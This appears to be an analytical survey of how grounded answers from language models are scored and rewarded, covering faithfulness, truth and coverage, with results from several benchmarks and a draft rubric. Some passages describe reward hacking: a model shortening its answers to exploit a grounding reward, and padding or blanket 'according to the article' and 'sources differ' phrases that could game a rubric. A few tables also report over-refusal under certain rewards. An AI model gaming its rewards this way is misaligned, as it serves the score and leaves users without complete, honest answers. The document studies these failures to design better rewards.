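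In December 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced version 2, which keeps the same prompts but replaces the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and slightly changes their instructions. On a new set of 320 labelled responses, the published precision and recall figures imply that the old judges passed 71% to 85% of ungrounded responses. GPT-5 passes 32% of them but also rejects 27% of grounded responses, while Gemini 2.5 Flash passes 51% and rejects 17%.

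Scores fell with the stricter judges. The best model in the original paper scored 83.6%, while the best of 15 newer models on version 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 74.2%. Gemini 3 Pro, which led the wider set of four FACTS benchmarks, scored 69.0%, and o4-mini came last with 29.3%. LLM Stats' score-tracking page, *FACTS Grounding*, lists Gemini 2.5 Flash at 85.3%, apparently on version 1. The model scored 69.9% on version 2, so a score is hard to interpret without the version number.

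Some later reports omit the grounding score. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026), a model card from March, gives only the model's score on the four-benchmark suite, 40.6%. The suite also tests factual recall, web search and questions about images, so this figure can't show how well the model keeps to a document.

The image benchmark in the same suite handles omissions better. Annotators list the essential facts for each question, and a judge checks separately whether the answer covers them and whether it contradicts anything known. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 64.7% of its answers and passed the coverage check in 59.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided contradictions less often (58.8%) but passed the coverage check more often (67.7%). The two models' overall accuracy scores are close, at 44.1% and 46.9%, so accuracy alone would hide this difference.

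### Formula 1, where the facts can be listed

Coverage scores are only as reliable as the list of needed facts, and for most questions that list depends on someone's judgement. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, reduces this problem by using timing data from Formula 1 races. Fixed rules extract the facts behind each strategic decision, such as the laps on which a driver stopped, the tyres fitted and the finishing position. A model receives the data and explains the decision in English, Spanish or Portuguese.

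Precision here is the model's faithfulness to the data, and recall, the share of the listed facts that it states correctly, is its coverage. These are the results in two of the languages, from a test sample of 207 decisions, with precision first and recall second:

| Model | Spanish | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.801 / 0.832 | 0.815 / 0.844 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.841 / 0.719 | 0.855 / 0.495 |
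| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.845 / 0.451 | 0.855 / 0.483 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.863 / 0.473 | 0.850 / 0.493 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.867 / 0.499 | 0.886 / 0.511 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.901 / 0.710 | 0.887 / 0.462 |

In Spanish, DeepSeek and Gemini have almost the same precision, but DeepSeek's answers include 72% of the facts and Gemini's only 45%. Across all three languages, precision stays between 0.80 and 0.90 while recall ranges from 0.42 to 0.84, so a faithfulness score alone would not capture most of the difference between these models.

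Santillana emphasises that in Portuguese the most precise model, Grok 4.3, comes last on F1, which combines precision and recall. That ranking is fragile, because Grok leads GPT-5.5 by only 0.001 on precision and trails Gemini by only 0.009 on F1. In English, Grok has the best F1 of the six models. A model's precision therefore does not determine how complete its answers are.

Santillana also tested whether the models leave facts out only because nobody asked for them. He gave five models a new prompt with instructions to state every fact the data supports. Average recall in English fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two models improved. This result is surprising and worth checking, especially since Santillana reports that failed calls to the claim extractor had at one point been counted as zeros, which changed a ranking until he rescored the answers.

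A second test with weather forecasts showed a similar pattern. In English, Grok had a precision of 0.945 and a recall of 0.508, compared with 0.864 and 0.850 for DeepSeek.

Even here, "complete" covers only the types of fact that the rules extract. One model named Verstappen as a driver's teammate and described an effect on the title race, although the data contained neither. It still got a perfect precision score, because the rules don't extract claims of those types.

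### Rewarding support, coverage or both

Roit and colleagues' summariser, trained with an entailment reward, had already learned to include less in its summaries. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, measured how rewarding support affects coverage and tried to restore the lost coverage with rubrics.

Two small models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, were trained on 4,000 prompts, half of them with documents. For each prompt, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash separately listed the points a good answer should contain. A third model merged the lists into at most 25 points and marked a point as required if either GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 Flash had.

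The grounding indicator G is 1 if a judge finds no unsupported or contradictory sentence in the answer, and 0 otherwise. The judge uses the document where there is one and general knowledge where there isn't, so G measures faithfulness on some prompts and factuality on others. Coverage C depends on the required points first:

C = 0.8 × (required points covered / required points), if any required point is missing

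C = 0.8 + 0.2 × (optional points covered / optional points), if none is missing

If the rubric has no optional points, C is at most 0.8. Optional points count only once the answer covers every required point. With five required points and two optional ones, an answer that covers four required points and both optional ones scores 0.64, the same as it would without the optional ones.

Wang and colleagues compared five rewards. Two of them use further terms: F, the number of supported sentences, and W, which is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over four test sets that score grounding. The last two columns are for tasks unlike those in training:

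| Reward | Grounding | Coverage | Factual sentences | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.126 | 0.208 |
| G | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| G + 0.1 log(1 + F) + 0.1 W | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.131 | 0.206 |
| 0.5 G + 0.5 C | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.135 | 0.180 |
| 0.5 G + 0.4 C + 0.1 W | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
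| C | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.159 | 0.376 |

Rewarding only grounding raised the share of fully supported answers from 0.214 to 0.412 but cut coverage from 0.459 to 0.334. Rewarding only coverage raised coverage, but fewer than one in ten answers was free of unsupported sentences. These answers had more than twice as many factual sentences as the untrained model's. Adding a bonus for the number of supported sentences produced longer answers than the untrained model's but slightly lower coverage. Such a bonus rewards every supported sentence equally, whether or not the user needs it.

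The averages exaggerate part of the effect because of one of the four test sets, which requires models to write biographies without a source document. On this set, Qwen's coverage fell from 0.39 to below 0.05 under every reward, including the one for coverage alone. The set accounts for about 70% of the average drop under the grounding reward. Wang and colleagues set these results aside because the models have too little information about the people, but that doesn't explain why coverage fell during training.

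Results on the FACTS Grounding prompts alone are cleaner, because every prompt has a document. Each cell gives grounding, then coverage:

| Reward | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.44 / 0.60 | 0.37 / 0.62 |
| G | 0.81 / 0.43 | 0.76 / 0.42 |
| G + 0.1 log(1 + F) + 0.1 W | 0.71 / 0.55 | 0.65 / 0.32 |
| 0.5 G + 0.5 C | 0.61 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.73 |
| 0.5 G + 0.4 C + 0.1 W | 0.58 / 0.75 | 0.77 / 0.70 |
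| C | 0.25 / 0.85 | 0.29 / 0.86 |

With the grounding reward, Qwen's answers shrank from 9.5 factual sentences to 4.6. The two rewards that combine grounding and coverage raised both measures above their starting points in each model. For DeepSeek, the equal-weight sum matched the grounding reward on grounding and had far better coverage, so the trade-off between grounding and coverage seen in Qwen is not inevitable.

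CL-bench grades answers against a checklist for each task, and the creative-writing score is how often a judge prefers the model's text to a fixed competitor's. Training on grounding alone made Qwen worse at both. The two rewards without a rubric hurt DeepSeek more, cutting its CL-bench score from 0.064 to 0.017 and 0.025, though the paper is inconsistent about which reward produced which score. Only the three-part reward with W improved on the untrained model in average grounding and both outside tasks for both model families. Its gain on CL-bench was small for Qwen (0.126 to 0.136), and the paper gives no margins of error.

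The same judge prompt scored answers in training and in the main evaluation, which may inflate the trained models' results. In early runs with the grounding reward, DeepSeek's answers shortened sharply within a few steps, an obvious way to exploit the reward, so Wang and colleagues added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge.

### One unsupported sentence in a full answer

The equal-weight sum can still give a poor answer the higher score. Suppose a rubric has five required points and two optional ones. A thin answer covers one required point and is fully supported. A full answer covers all five required points and one optional one but contains one unsupported sentence.

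| Answer | G | C | 0.5 G + 0.5 C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin, fully supported | 1 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Full, one unsupported sentence | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Full, with that sentence deleted | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The thin answer scores higher than the flawed full one, although most users would probably prefer the full one. The full answer with the bad sentence deleted scores highest by far. If the model also produces that version, GRPO compares each of the three scores with their average of 0.66, and both the thin answer and the flawed one become less likely. The sum therefore works best for a model that already writes some full and clean answers. If the model never writes them, training pushes it towards thin ones.

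The full answer scores higher than the thin one if the weight on G is below about 0.43. Wang and colleagues' three-part reward keeps that weight at 0.5, so the thin answer still scores higher, by 0.56 to 0.46, even if the judge prefers the full answer and gives it the extra 0.1. G also has a flaw that no choice of weights fixes. It falls to 0 at the first unsupported sentence, so the model receives no further penalty for adding more.

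Grading by sentence removes this flaw. If G becomes the share of supported sentences, and the full answer has ten sentences, one of them unsupported, it scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.90, against 0.58 for the thin answer. Each further unsupported sentence that replaces a supported one lowers the score by another 0.05. But that is a small penalty for an invented fact, and padding reduces it further. Adding ten trivial supported sentences raises the share from 0.90 to 0.95, even though the answer still contains the invented fact.

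Without a coverage term, grading by sentence doesn't prevent thin answers either. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for the share of supported sentences and tested it on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with retrieved passages. They also tried adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model, or one for copying:

| Training | Supported sentences | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected short answers found |
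|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 73.5 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Share of supported sentences | 98.9% | 13.7 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a drift penalty | 92.3% | 60.0 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a copying penalty | 92.0% | 36.9 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

A sentence is "empty" if the checker accepts it given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column is the closest measure of coverage in the table, and it decreased with all three rewards while the share of supported sentences rose. Penalising copying led the model to refuse most questions.

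Pham and colleagues designed a reward that credits a sentence only if the model wrote it rather than copied it, it adds information that isn't in the question, and the passages support it. Training then adjusts the model using each sentence's credit rather than the whole answer's. Across four models and five datasets, the median effect was a 46% increase in the number of supported sentences in the model's own words and a 38% lower error rate among the sentences it wrote. The reward still doesn't measure whether those sentences contain what the user needs, and two language-model judges rated the resulting answers about the same as the starting model's.

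How much an error should cost, compared with an omission, is a separate choice. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, set that price explicitly in GAMUT, a benchmark of 1,813 questions about photographs. Their checklist has three tiers of importance, weighted 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Within each tier, the score is:

(met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) / (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

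In a tier with five checks, an answer that meets one and omits four scores 0.20. An answer that meets four and omits the last scores 0.80, but if it gets the last one wrong, it scores (4 − 2) / (4 + 2), or 0.33. The error more than halves the score, but the answer still scores higher than the one that met only one check. If a model knows four of the facts, guessing the fifth raises its expected score only if the guess has a better than 70% chance of being right.

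Other reward values produce very different behaviour. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an earlier paper by several members of Wang and colleagues' team, gives short answers 1 point if they are right, 0.1 for declining to answer and 0 if they are wrong. Under that rule, guessing scores higher on average than declining whenever the guess has more than a 10% chance of being right.

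GAMUT's checklist also handles questions with many acceptable answers. For a question about dishes that use a certain ingredient, a check may require at least two from a list of seven, with smaller additional credit for naming more. A dish outside the list doesn't affect the score, so an invented one isn't penalised unless it contradicts another check. Even so, the best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored only 58.7%.

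## Writing faithfulness and truth into a rubric for grounded answers

A coverage list specifies what an answer should contain. A rubric also has to specify whether a claim is penalised for lacking support in the documents or for being false. The simplest choice is to keep the summarisation criterion and pass an answer if the supplied documents support every claim in it.

There is a good argument for this. A grounded answer, like a summary, is text written from documents, and a judge can check it against them without knowing anything else about the subject. A standard that works for summaries should therefore work for answers. But the argument relies on four premises:

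1. There is one fixed source.
2. The source is right and up to date.
3. The user wants to know what the source says.
4. The user doesn't want anything added from outside it.

When the third premise holds strictly, the second hardly matters. For example, a historian who asks what a newspaper reported in 1931 wants to know what it printed, including any mistakes.

### One fixed source

The first premise holds when a tenant uploads a lease and asks how much notice to give. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, graded AI legal research tools on whether their answers were true. They suggest that agreement between the output and the input would matter more for contract analysis and summarisation.

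The premise fails when documents disagree. *RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on pairs of answers written from retrieved documents, and for some questions it includes false documents written by GPT-4o. When one question asks for the highest mountain in Great Britain, some passages correctly name Ben Nevis, but four name "Mount Glencoe". Both answers pass if support from a single document is enough, as it is for MiniCheck, and both fail if a claim can't be contradicted by any document. The preferred answer in the benchmark gives Ben Nevis and adds that the four other references are wrong.

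A legal document can also contain both a rule and its rejection. Magesh and colleagues found that LexisNexis's tool presented a rule on vehicle searches as good law while citing the case that had overturned it. The same tool described a Missouri ban on camping on state land and cited the case in which the state's supreme court struck the ban down. Courts usually describe a rule before they reject it, so both of the tool's statements might pass a check that compares them with only one passage of the cited case.

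### A right and current source

The second premise is safe if a user asks when the Mill Street library closes and supplies the library's latest notice. It fails for pages that were once right but are now out of date. Before their main test, Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's tool about the "undue burden" standard in abortion cases. The tool presented the standard as current law, although it comes from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It cited a later case that describes *Casey*. That case is real and no court had overturned it, so a check against the cited document could pass the outdated answer.

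### A question about the documents

Some tests make the third premise true by design. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026), the instructions tell models to use only the provided context and to answer "I don't know" when it is insufficient. A correct answer from memory counts as a failure because the test measures how well a model keeps to the context.

People who use a search assistant usually have a question about the world. *RAGferee*, by Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, reproduces a test case in which the question is what "mTOR" stands for and the only document is an abstract about the hormone ghrelin that never mentions mTOR. One response points out the gap and then gives the correct expansion, "mechanistic Target of Rapamycin". The other, which the answer key marks as better, declines to answer. Most people who asked that question would want the expansion. The rejected response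 is at fault for speculating that mTOR is probably relevant to the study. But the preferred response also reveals the expansion, by saying that the context would need to cover the "mechanistic target of rapamycin".

### No additions from outside

A lawyer who asks for a summary of a witness statement wants nothing that the witness didn't say, so the fourth premise holds. It fails when the user needs a warning that the source doesn't contain. Suppose a user mentions having just used an acidic limescale remover, and supplies a cleaning guide that recommends bleach for a stained toilet. Mixing the two releases toxic chlorine gas, which the guide doesn't mention. A strict support check would fail an answer with the warning and pass one without it.

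Developers can require such additions. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated businesses, gives its judge a checklist for each task, which can include information the agent must disclose. The warning about bleach could be a required point in the same way, so that the judge doesn't have to decide whether unrequested advice is welcome.

A judge prompt in *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether judges favour their own answers, instead makes the criterion depend on the task. A response is unfaithful if it clearly contradicts the context, or if it isn't based on the context when the task implies that it must be. Otherwise the model may use its own knowledge. This criterion handles many questions about the world, but it still marks S7, the correct opening year, as unfaithful because the article contradicts that year.

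### Four designs compared

A developer could check only support, check only truth, merge the two or score them separately. Wang and colleagues used a merged criterion in their grounding reward, which checks claims against the context if there is one and against world knowledge otherwise. These are the verdicts on the bridge sentences, assuming that the judge makes no mistakes and has reliable outside evidence:

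| | Source only | Truth only | Merged | Separate scores (support, truth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, shut over cracked cables | pass | pass | pass | pass, pass |
| S2, £670,000 a month | pass | pass | pass | pass, pass |
| S3, four cables | fail | fail | fail | fail, fail |
| S4, coast road | fail | pass | fail | fail, pass |
| S5, mayor resigned | fail | fail | fail | fail, fail |
| S6, opened in 1931 | pass | fail | pass | pass, fail |
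| S7, opened in 1932 | fail | pass | fail | fail, pass |

The merged criterion gives the same verdicts as the source-only one because the bridge article is present. It lets one instruction cover every prompt, but it makes the verdict depend on whether a document is attached. For example, the correct expansion of mTOR passes when there is no document and fails when a search engine has retrieved an abstract about ghrelin, even though the question and the facts are the same.

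Checking only truth avoids that problem and catches the newspaper's mistake in S6. However, it gives the same credit to a claim the user can look up in the documents as to one that came from the model's training.

Separate scores keep the most information, but S4 and S7 still get the same pair of verdicts. A developer who wants to distinguish an addition from a correction needs a third label for contradicting the source. Separate scores also leave open how the reward should treat a mixed result. If it averages the two scores equally, S4, S6 and S7 all get 0.5, so repeating a false year gets the same reward as adding a true detail.

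### "According to the article"

The sentence "According to the article, the bridge opened in 1931" is both faithful and true, because it is a claim about the article, which does give that year. S6 is false only because it leaves out the attribution. In the Attributable to Identified Sources test, the annotator adds "according to", but here the words are part of the answer and change what it asserts. A judge that splits answers into claims has to keep these words, or it will check whether the bridge opened in 1931 and mark the claim false.

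A rubric shouldn't require attribution in every sentence. The reader of a summary already knows where the claims come from, so repeating the source is tedious. A model could also exploit the requirement by putting "according to the article" in front of every claim, and so never fail the rubric's truth criterion.

Attribution is worth requiring when the documents disagree, when a document is old and the fact may have changed, or when the claim comes from someone with an interest in the matter, such as a company describing its own product. If the judge has good evidence that the source is wrong and the user wants to know the bridge's age, the answer should also note the conflict: "The article gives 1931, but public records give 1932." A source-only criterion would mark the second half of that sentence as unsupported, although this user needs it most.

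### Separate grades for legal research

The study by Magesh and colleagues shows how separate grading works in practice. In spring 2024 they put 202 legal questions to three commercial research tools, which search legal databases and write answers with citations. People with legal expertise graded each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. They then gave each correct answer one of three grades for groundedness:

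- Grounded: the key claims cite legal documents that support them and apply to the question.
- Misgrounded: the answer has citations, but the cited source does not support the claim or does not apply.
- Ungrounded: the key claims have no citation.

For example, an answer may correctly state that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cite *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The answer is true but misgrounded. A criterion that checked only whether the claim is true would pass this answer, and a lawyer who relied on the citation would be embarrassed in court.

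The final grades combine the two scales. An answer is "accurate" if it is correct and grounded, "hallucinated" if it is incorrect or misgrounded, and "incomplete" if it is a refusal or is ungrounded.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% |

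Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate, but Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to most questions. Among the answers that were not incomplete, the hallucination rate was about 21% for Lexis+ AI and about 46% for Ask Practical Law AI. The tools have changed since, so these figures are weak evidence about current products. The grading scheme was fairly reliable. A fourth person, who knew only the written criteria, graded 48 answers and gave the same final grade as the original graders on 85.4% of them (kappa 0.77).

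A reward would need two changes to this scheme. First, it would need to grade incorrect answers for groundedness, which Magesh and colleagues did not do. Their grades can't distinguish an answer that repeats a source's mistake, like S6, from one that misreads the source, like S3. The first fault requires better documents or more scepticism, and the second requires more careful reading.

Second, they use "grounded" as lawyers do, to mean based on the law that governs the question. If the search returns a case from the wrong jurisdiction and the answer reports it accurately, they call the answer misgrounded, though computer scientists would call it grounded. This definition suits a test of a whole product, because the user suffers whichever part failed, but in training it would penalise the writing model for what the search engine returned.

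### TRM, a reward model that checks support before truth

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, trained a reward model to make both judgements about every sentence. Their questions came from Tencent's search engine in China, and each answer had supporting documents. One annotator labelled each sentence as faithful or unfaithful to the documents. A second annotator saw that label, checked whether the sentence was true, using web searches and reference works where useful, and wrote a short reason. The four combinations, with examples from the paper, are:

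| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Vodka can contain up to 96% alcohol, as the document states. | A seller who fails to deliver owes three to ten times the price, as the document wrongly states. |
| Unfaithful | Ham sausage has about 212 kcal per 100 g, a figure with no direct source. | Sketching a cube teaches students to combine square and round forms. |

The dataset has 93,322 sentences from 8,648 answers, and about 87% of the sentences are true. Ma and colleagues' table of the dataset doesn't break the sentences down by both faithfulness and truth, so it doesn't show how often a faithful sentence was false. That rate would indicate how much a separate truth criterion adds for ordinary search questions.

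The reward model, called TRM, imitates the annotators. For each sentence it outputs a faithfulness label, a reason and then a correctness label. After training on the human labels, it goes through reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = correctness score + 0.5 × faithfulness score

There is also a bonus for catching false sentences, because they are rare.

The paper compares TRM with simpler reward models on 214 questions, most with four candidate answers. The first column of results gives F1 for finding false sentences, and the second shows how often the model identified the answer with the largest share of false sentences:

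| Reward model | F1 for false sentences | Worst answer identified |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole answer | 0.256 | 32.2% |
| Correctness label for each sentence | 0.319 | 34.8% |
| Faithfulness label, then correctness | 0.324 | 34.8% |
| Faithfulness, reason, correctness (TRM) | 0.338 | 36.4% |
| TRM after reinforcement learning | 0.345 | 36.9% |

All of these scores are low. About 12% of the test sentences are false, so flagging every sentence would give an F1 of 0.22. The faithfulness label alone raises F1 only from 0.319 to 0.324, and the written reason contributes more. The final model beats plain correctness labels at identifying the worst answer by about two percentage points, or four or five questions out of 214. These results are weak evidence that checking support first makes a judge much better at recognising falsehoods.

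TRM looks more useful as part of a training reward. Ma and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write answers, using TRM's correctness labels, a preference model that judges which of two answers is more useful, or both. They tested it on 94 difficult Tencent questions and 100 questions from CRUD, a public Chinese dataset. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, with known errors supplied for the Tencent questions. Each cell gives the number of fully correct answers, then the average share of correct sentences:

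| Reward | Tencent (94 questions) | CRUD (100 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 48 / 88.8% | 66 / 90.8% |
| Preference only | 53 / 86.7% | 76 / 91.8% |
| TRM only | 50 / 88.8% | 84 / 89.5% |
| Both | 59 / 91.6% | 86 / 94.9% |

The combination did best on every measure, including usefulness. On the Tencent questions, GPT-4.1 preferred its answers in 43 cases and the untrained model's in 20. TRM alone produced only two more fully correct answers on the Tencent questions and 18 more on CRUD. The average share of correct sentences on CRUD fell slightly, however, so the answers that still had errors must have had a higher proportion of incorrect sentences. The test sets are small, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

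Only TRM's correctness label enters the reward for the answer-writing model. The faithfulness label helps to train TRM, but a true sentence from memory gets the same reward as a true sentence from the documents. Of the four designs, this is the one that trains the answer-writing model on truth only, and it tolerates helpful additions. In the ham sausage example, the annotator credits the answer for advising moderation, although the advice has no direct source.

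The paper's opening example does not support its argument well. The question is when George Orwell wrote *1984*, the document gives only the publication year, 1949, and the answer is that he wrote it in 1949. Ma and colleagues call this over-reliance on a correct but misleading source, because the book was written in 1948. But authors often finish a book the year before it appears, so "published in 1949" doesn't entail "written in 1949", and the answer already fails a strict test of faithfulness. The claim about the seller's penalty is a better example, because it is false even though the document supports it.

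The two labels also overlap in TRM's prompt. The prompt counts a reasonable inference as faithful, but lists "reasonable inference based on the source and common sense" under "unfaithful but correct". S2, the monthly repair cost, fits both descriptions. The prompt reserves "incorrect" for sentences that can't be reasonably inferred from the context or common sense, so a plausible falsehood may be labelled correct.

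### What preference data reward

When a reward model learns from pairs of answers, whoever chooses the pairs decides how support, refusal and completeness rank. Coman and colleagues built 5,000 pairs from questions that people had put to a search engine, and used 4,000 of them for training. A language model labelled the candidate answers, and simple rules then picked the winner:

- If the documents contain the answer, the preferred response addresses the question and the documents support it. The rejected one either misses the question or contains unsupported claims.
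- If the documents do not contain the answer, the preferred response declines to answer and the rejected one attempts it.

The label for support is called "factuality", but its prompt is for checking whether the context entails each sentence, and it forbids world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial". The pairs therefore teach a model to judge answers only against the source, so a true answer from memory ranks below a refusal.

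On ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 test pairs that includes the mTOR question, the best of the resulting reward models chose the preferred answer far more often than a general-purpose model trained on 80,000 pairs. Random guessing would choose the preferred answer 50% of the time.

| Type of pair | General-purpose model (27 billion parameters) | RAGferee model (24 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing when the context lacks the answer | 23.2% | 81.6% |
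| Answering when the context has it | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| Faithfulness, question answering | 76.8% | 87.2% |
| Completeness, question answering | 64.4% | 65.6% |
| Completeness, summarisation | 69.7% | 65.3% |
| All pairs | 59.7% | 75.2% |

The general-purpose model usually ranked an attempted answer above a refusal, even when the context lacked the answer. Training on the new pairs reversed this but did little to improve its judgments of completeness, probably because none of the selection rules pairs a complete answer with a partial one. The prompt for language-model judges on the same benchmark ranks the qualities explicitly. Faithfulness comes first, completeness matters only if the answers are equally faithful, and conciseness breaks any remaining tie. An incomplete answer with no unsupported claims therefore beats a complete answer with one.

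Jin and colleagues rank the same qualities differently across their benchmark. Their helpfulness pairs favour answers that are faithful to the retrieved documents, and their abstention pairs favour refusing when the documents lack the answer. In one example, the question is who composed "I Bet". The preferred response is that the references don't name the composer, and the rejected one guesses Richard Rodgers based on another song. Refusal is clearly better there, whereas the rejected mTOR answer was right. In the pairs with planted false documents, however, the true answer is preferred even though some documents support the false one.

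Four language models scored the answers in *RAG-RewardBench*, and their averaged scores agreed well with a human annotator on 300 sampled pairs (a correlation of 0.84). The best of the 45 reward models tested chose the preferred answer in 78.3% of all pairs.

The four source-only reward models that Coman and colleagues trained chose the preferred answer in 37% to 48% of the pairs with planted falsehoods, which is worse than guessing. When the researchers hid the documents, they scored 66% to 72%. The general-purpose model scored about 78% with or without the documents. A natural explanation is that models trained to favour whatever the documents support also favour a planted falsehood, and rely on background knowledge when the documents are hidden.

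Another explanation, from Coman and colleagues, is that the benchmark's synthetic pairs often reward general answer quality and make little use of the documents. Their models also improved without documents on pairs about harmful or private requests, which have nothing to do with planted falsehoods. Both explanations may be partly right. Either way, a developer who mixes the two kinds of preference data without specifying which task the reward model is grading trains it on conflicting instructions.

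### A draft rubric

The task therefore has to be settled before grading starts. For each prompt, the developer should record whether the request is about the documents or about the world, and list the points a good answer needs. The judge should also get the date and standing of each document, along with any reliable outside evidence. For a question about the world, the rubric could then be:

1. **Support.** The documents support every claim, except those the answer marks as coming from elsewhere. Paraphrase and arithmetic are acceptable, but specialist knowledge counts as an outside source.
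2. **Truth.** No claim is false according to the evidence supplied to the judge. If the answer attributes a claim to a document, the judge checks that the document contains it.
3. **Conflict.** If the documents disagree with one another or with the outside evidence on a point that matters, the answer points this out and indicates which version is better supported.
4. **Coverage.** The answer contains the required points, including any required warning. If the evidence doesn't settle a point, the answer admits it.

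For a request about the documents, such as a request for a summary, the developer would drop the truth criterion, limit the conflict criterion to disagreements between the documents, and allow information from outside the documents only in required warnings.

Suppose a user asks when the Alder Bay bridge opened, and the judge has both the article and the public records. The one required point is the correct year, 1932.

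| Answer | Support | Truth | Conflict | Coverage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1931. | pass | fail | fail | fail | 0.25 |
| According to the article, it opened in 1931. | pass | pass | fail | fail | 0.50 |
| It opened in 1932. | fail | pass | fail | pass | 0.50 |
| The article gives 1931, but public records give 1932. | pass | pass | pass | pass | 1.00 |

Equal weights are only a starting point. Many users would prefer the third answer to the second, and a developer who agrees can give coverage more weight than support. A developer can instead make some criteria compulsory. In *CXBench*, failing any item on the judge's checklist, however minor, fails that part of the assessment. This makes sense for deciding whether an agent follows regulations, but it is riskier in training, where a nearly correct answer would score no higher than a useless one. Wang and colleagues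 report that multiplying coverage by grounding, so that one unsupported sentence reduces the whole score to zero, hurt performance on unfamiliar tasks much as grounding alone did, but their main results table has no figures for that version.

Each criterion is open to a serious objection. The objection to requiring support is that a user with a question about the world may not care whether a true claim came from a document, and labels such as "from general knowledge" make an answer tiresome to read. But an unlabelled claim looks as though the documents back it, and a user who wants to check it has no source to consult. It seems right to penalise such a claim, but less than a false one. Magesh and colleagues similarly classed correct answers without citations as incomplete, not hallucinated.

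The truth criterion may reward agreement with the judge, whose evidence and memory can both be wrong. Even TRM, after training on about 84,000 labelled sentences, was poor at finding false ones. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) also cites evidence that casts doubt on whether judges follow their written instructions or use new information in the context. It would help to let the judge mark a claim "unknown" and leave it out of the truth score. A model might then write claims that nobody can check, and mark them as outside knowledge to get past the support criterion too. The developer would therefore have to limit how many such claims an answer may contain.

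If the judge only checks whether an answer notes a conflict between sources, a model can pass by adding "sources differ" to every answer. The judge should therefore treat a note about a nonexistent conflict as a false claim. Conflict notes can also give an unreliable website the same standing as an official record.

Coverage depends on foreseeing what the user needs, and nobody can list every necessary warning in advance. A cautious developer will list too many, and users will learn to skip them. The developer could instead require any warning that a competent expert would give, which would cover the bleach and limescale remover even if nobody had thought of them. But the judge would then have to decide which additions are welcome, and the list was meant to avoid that.
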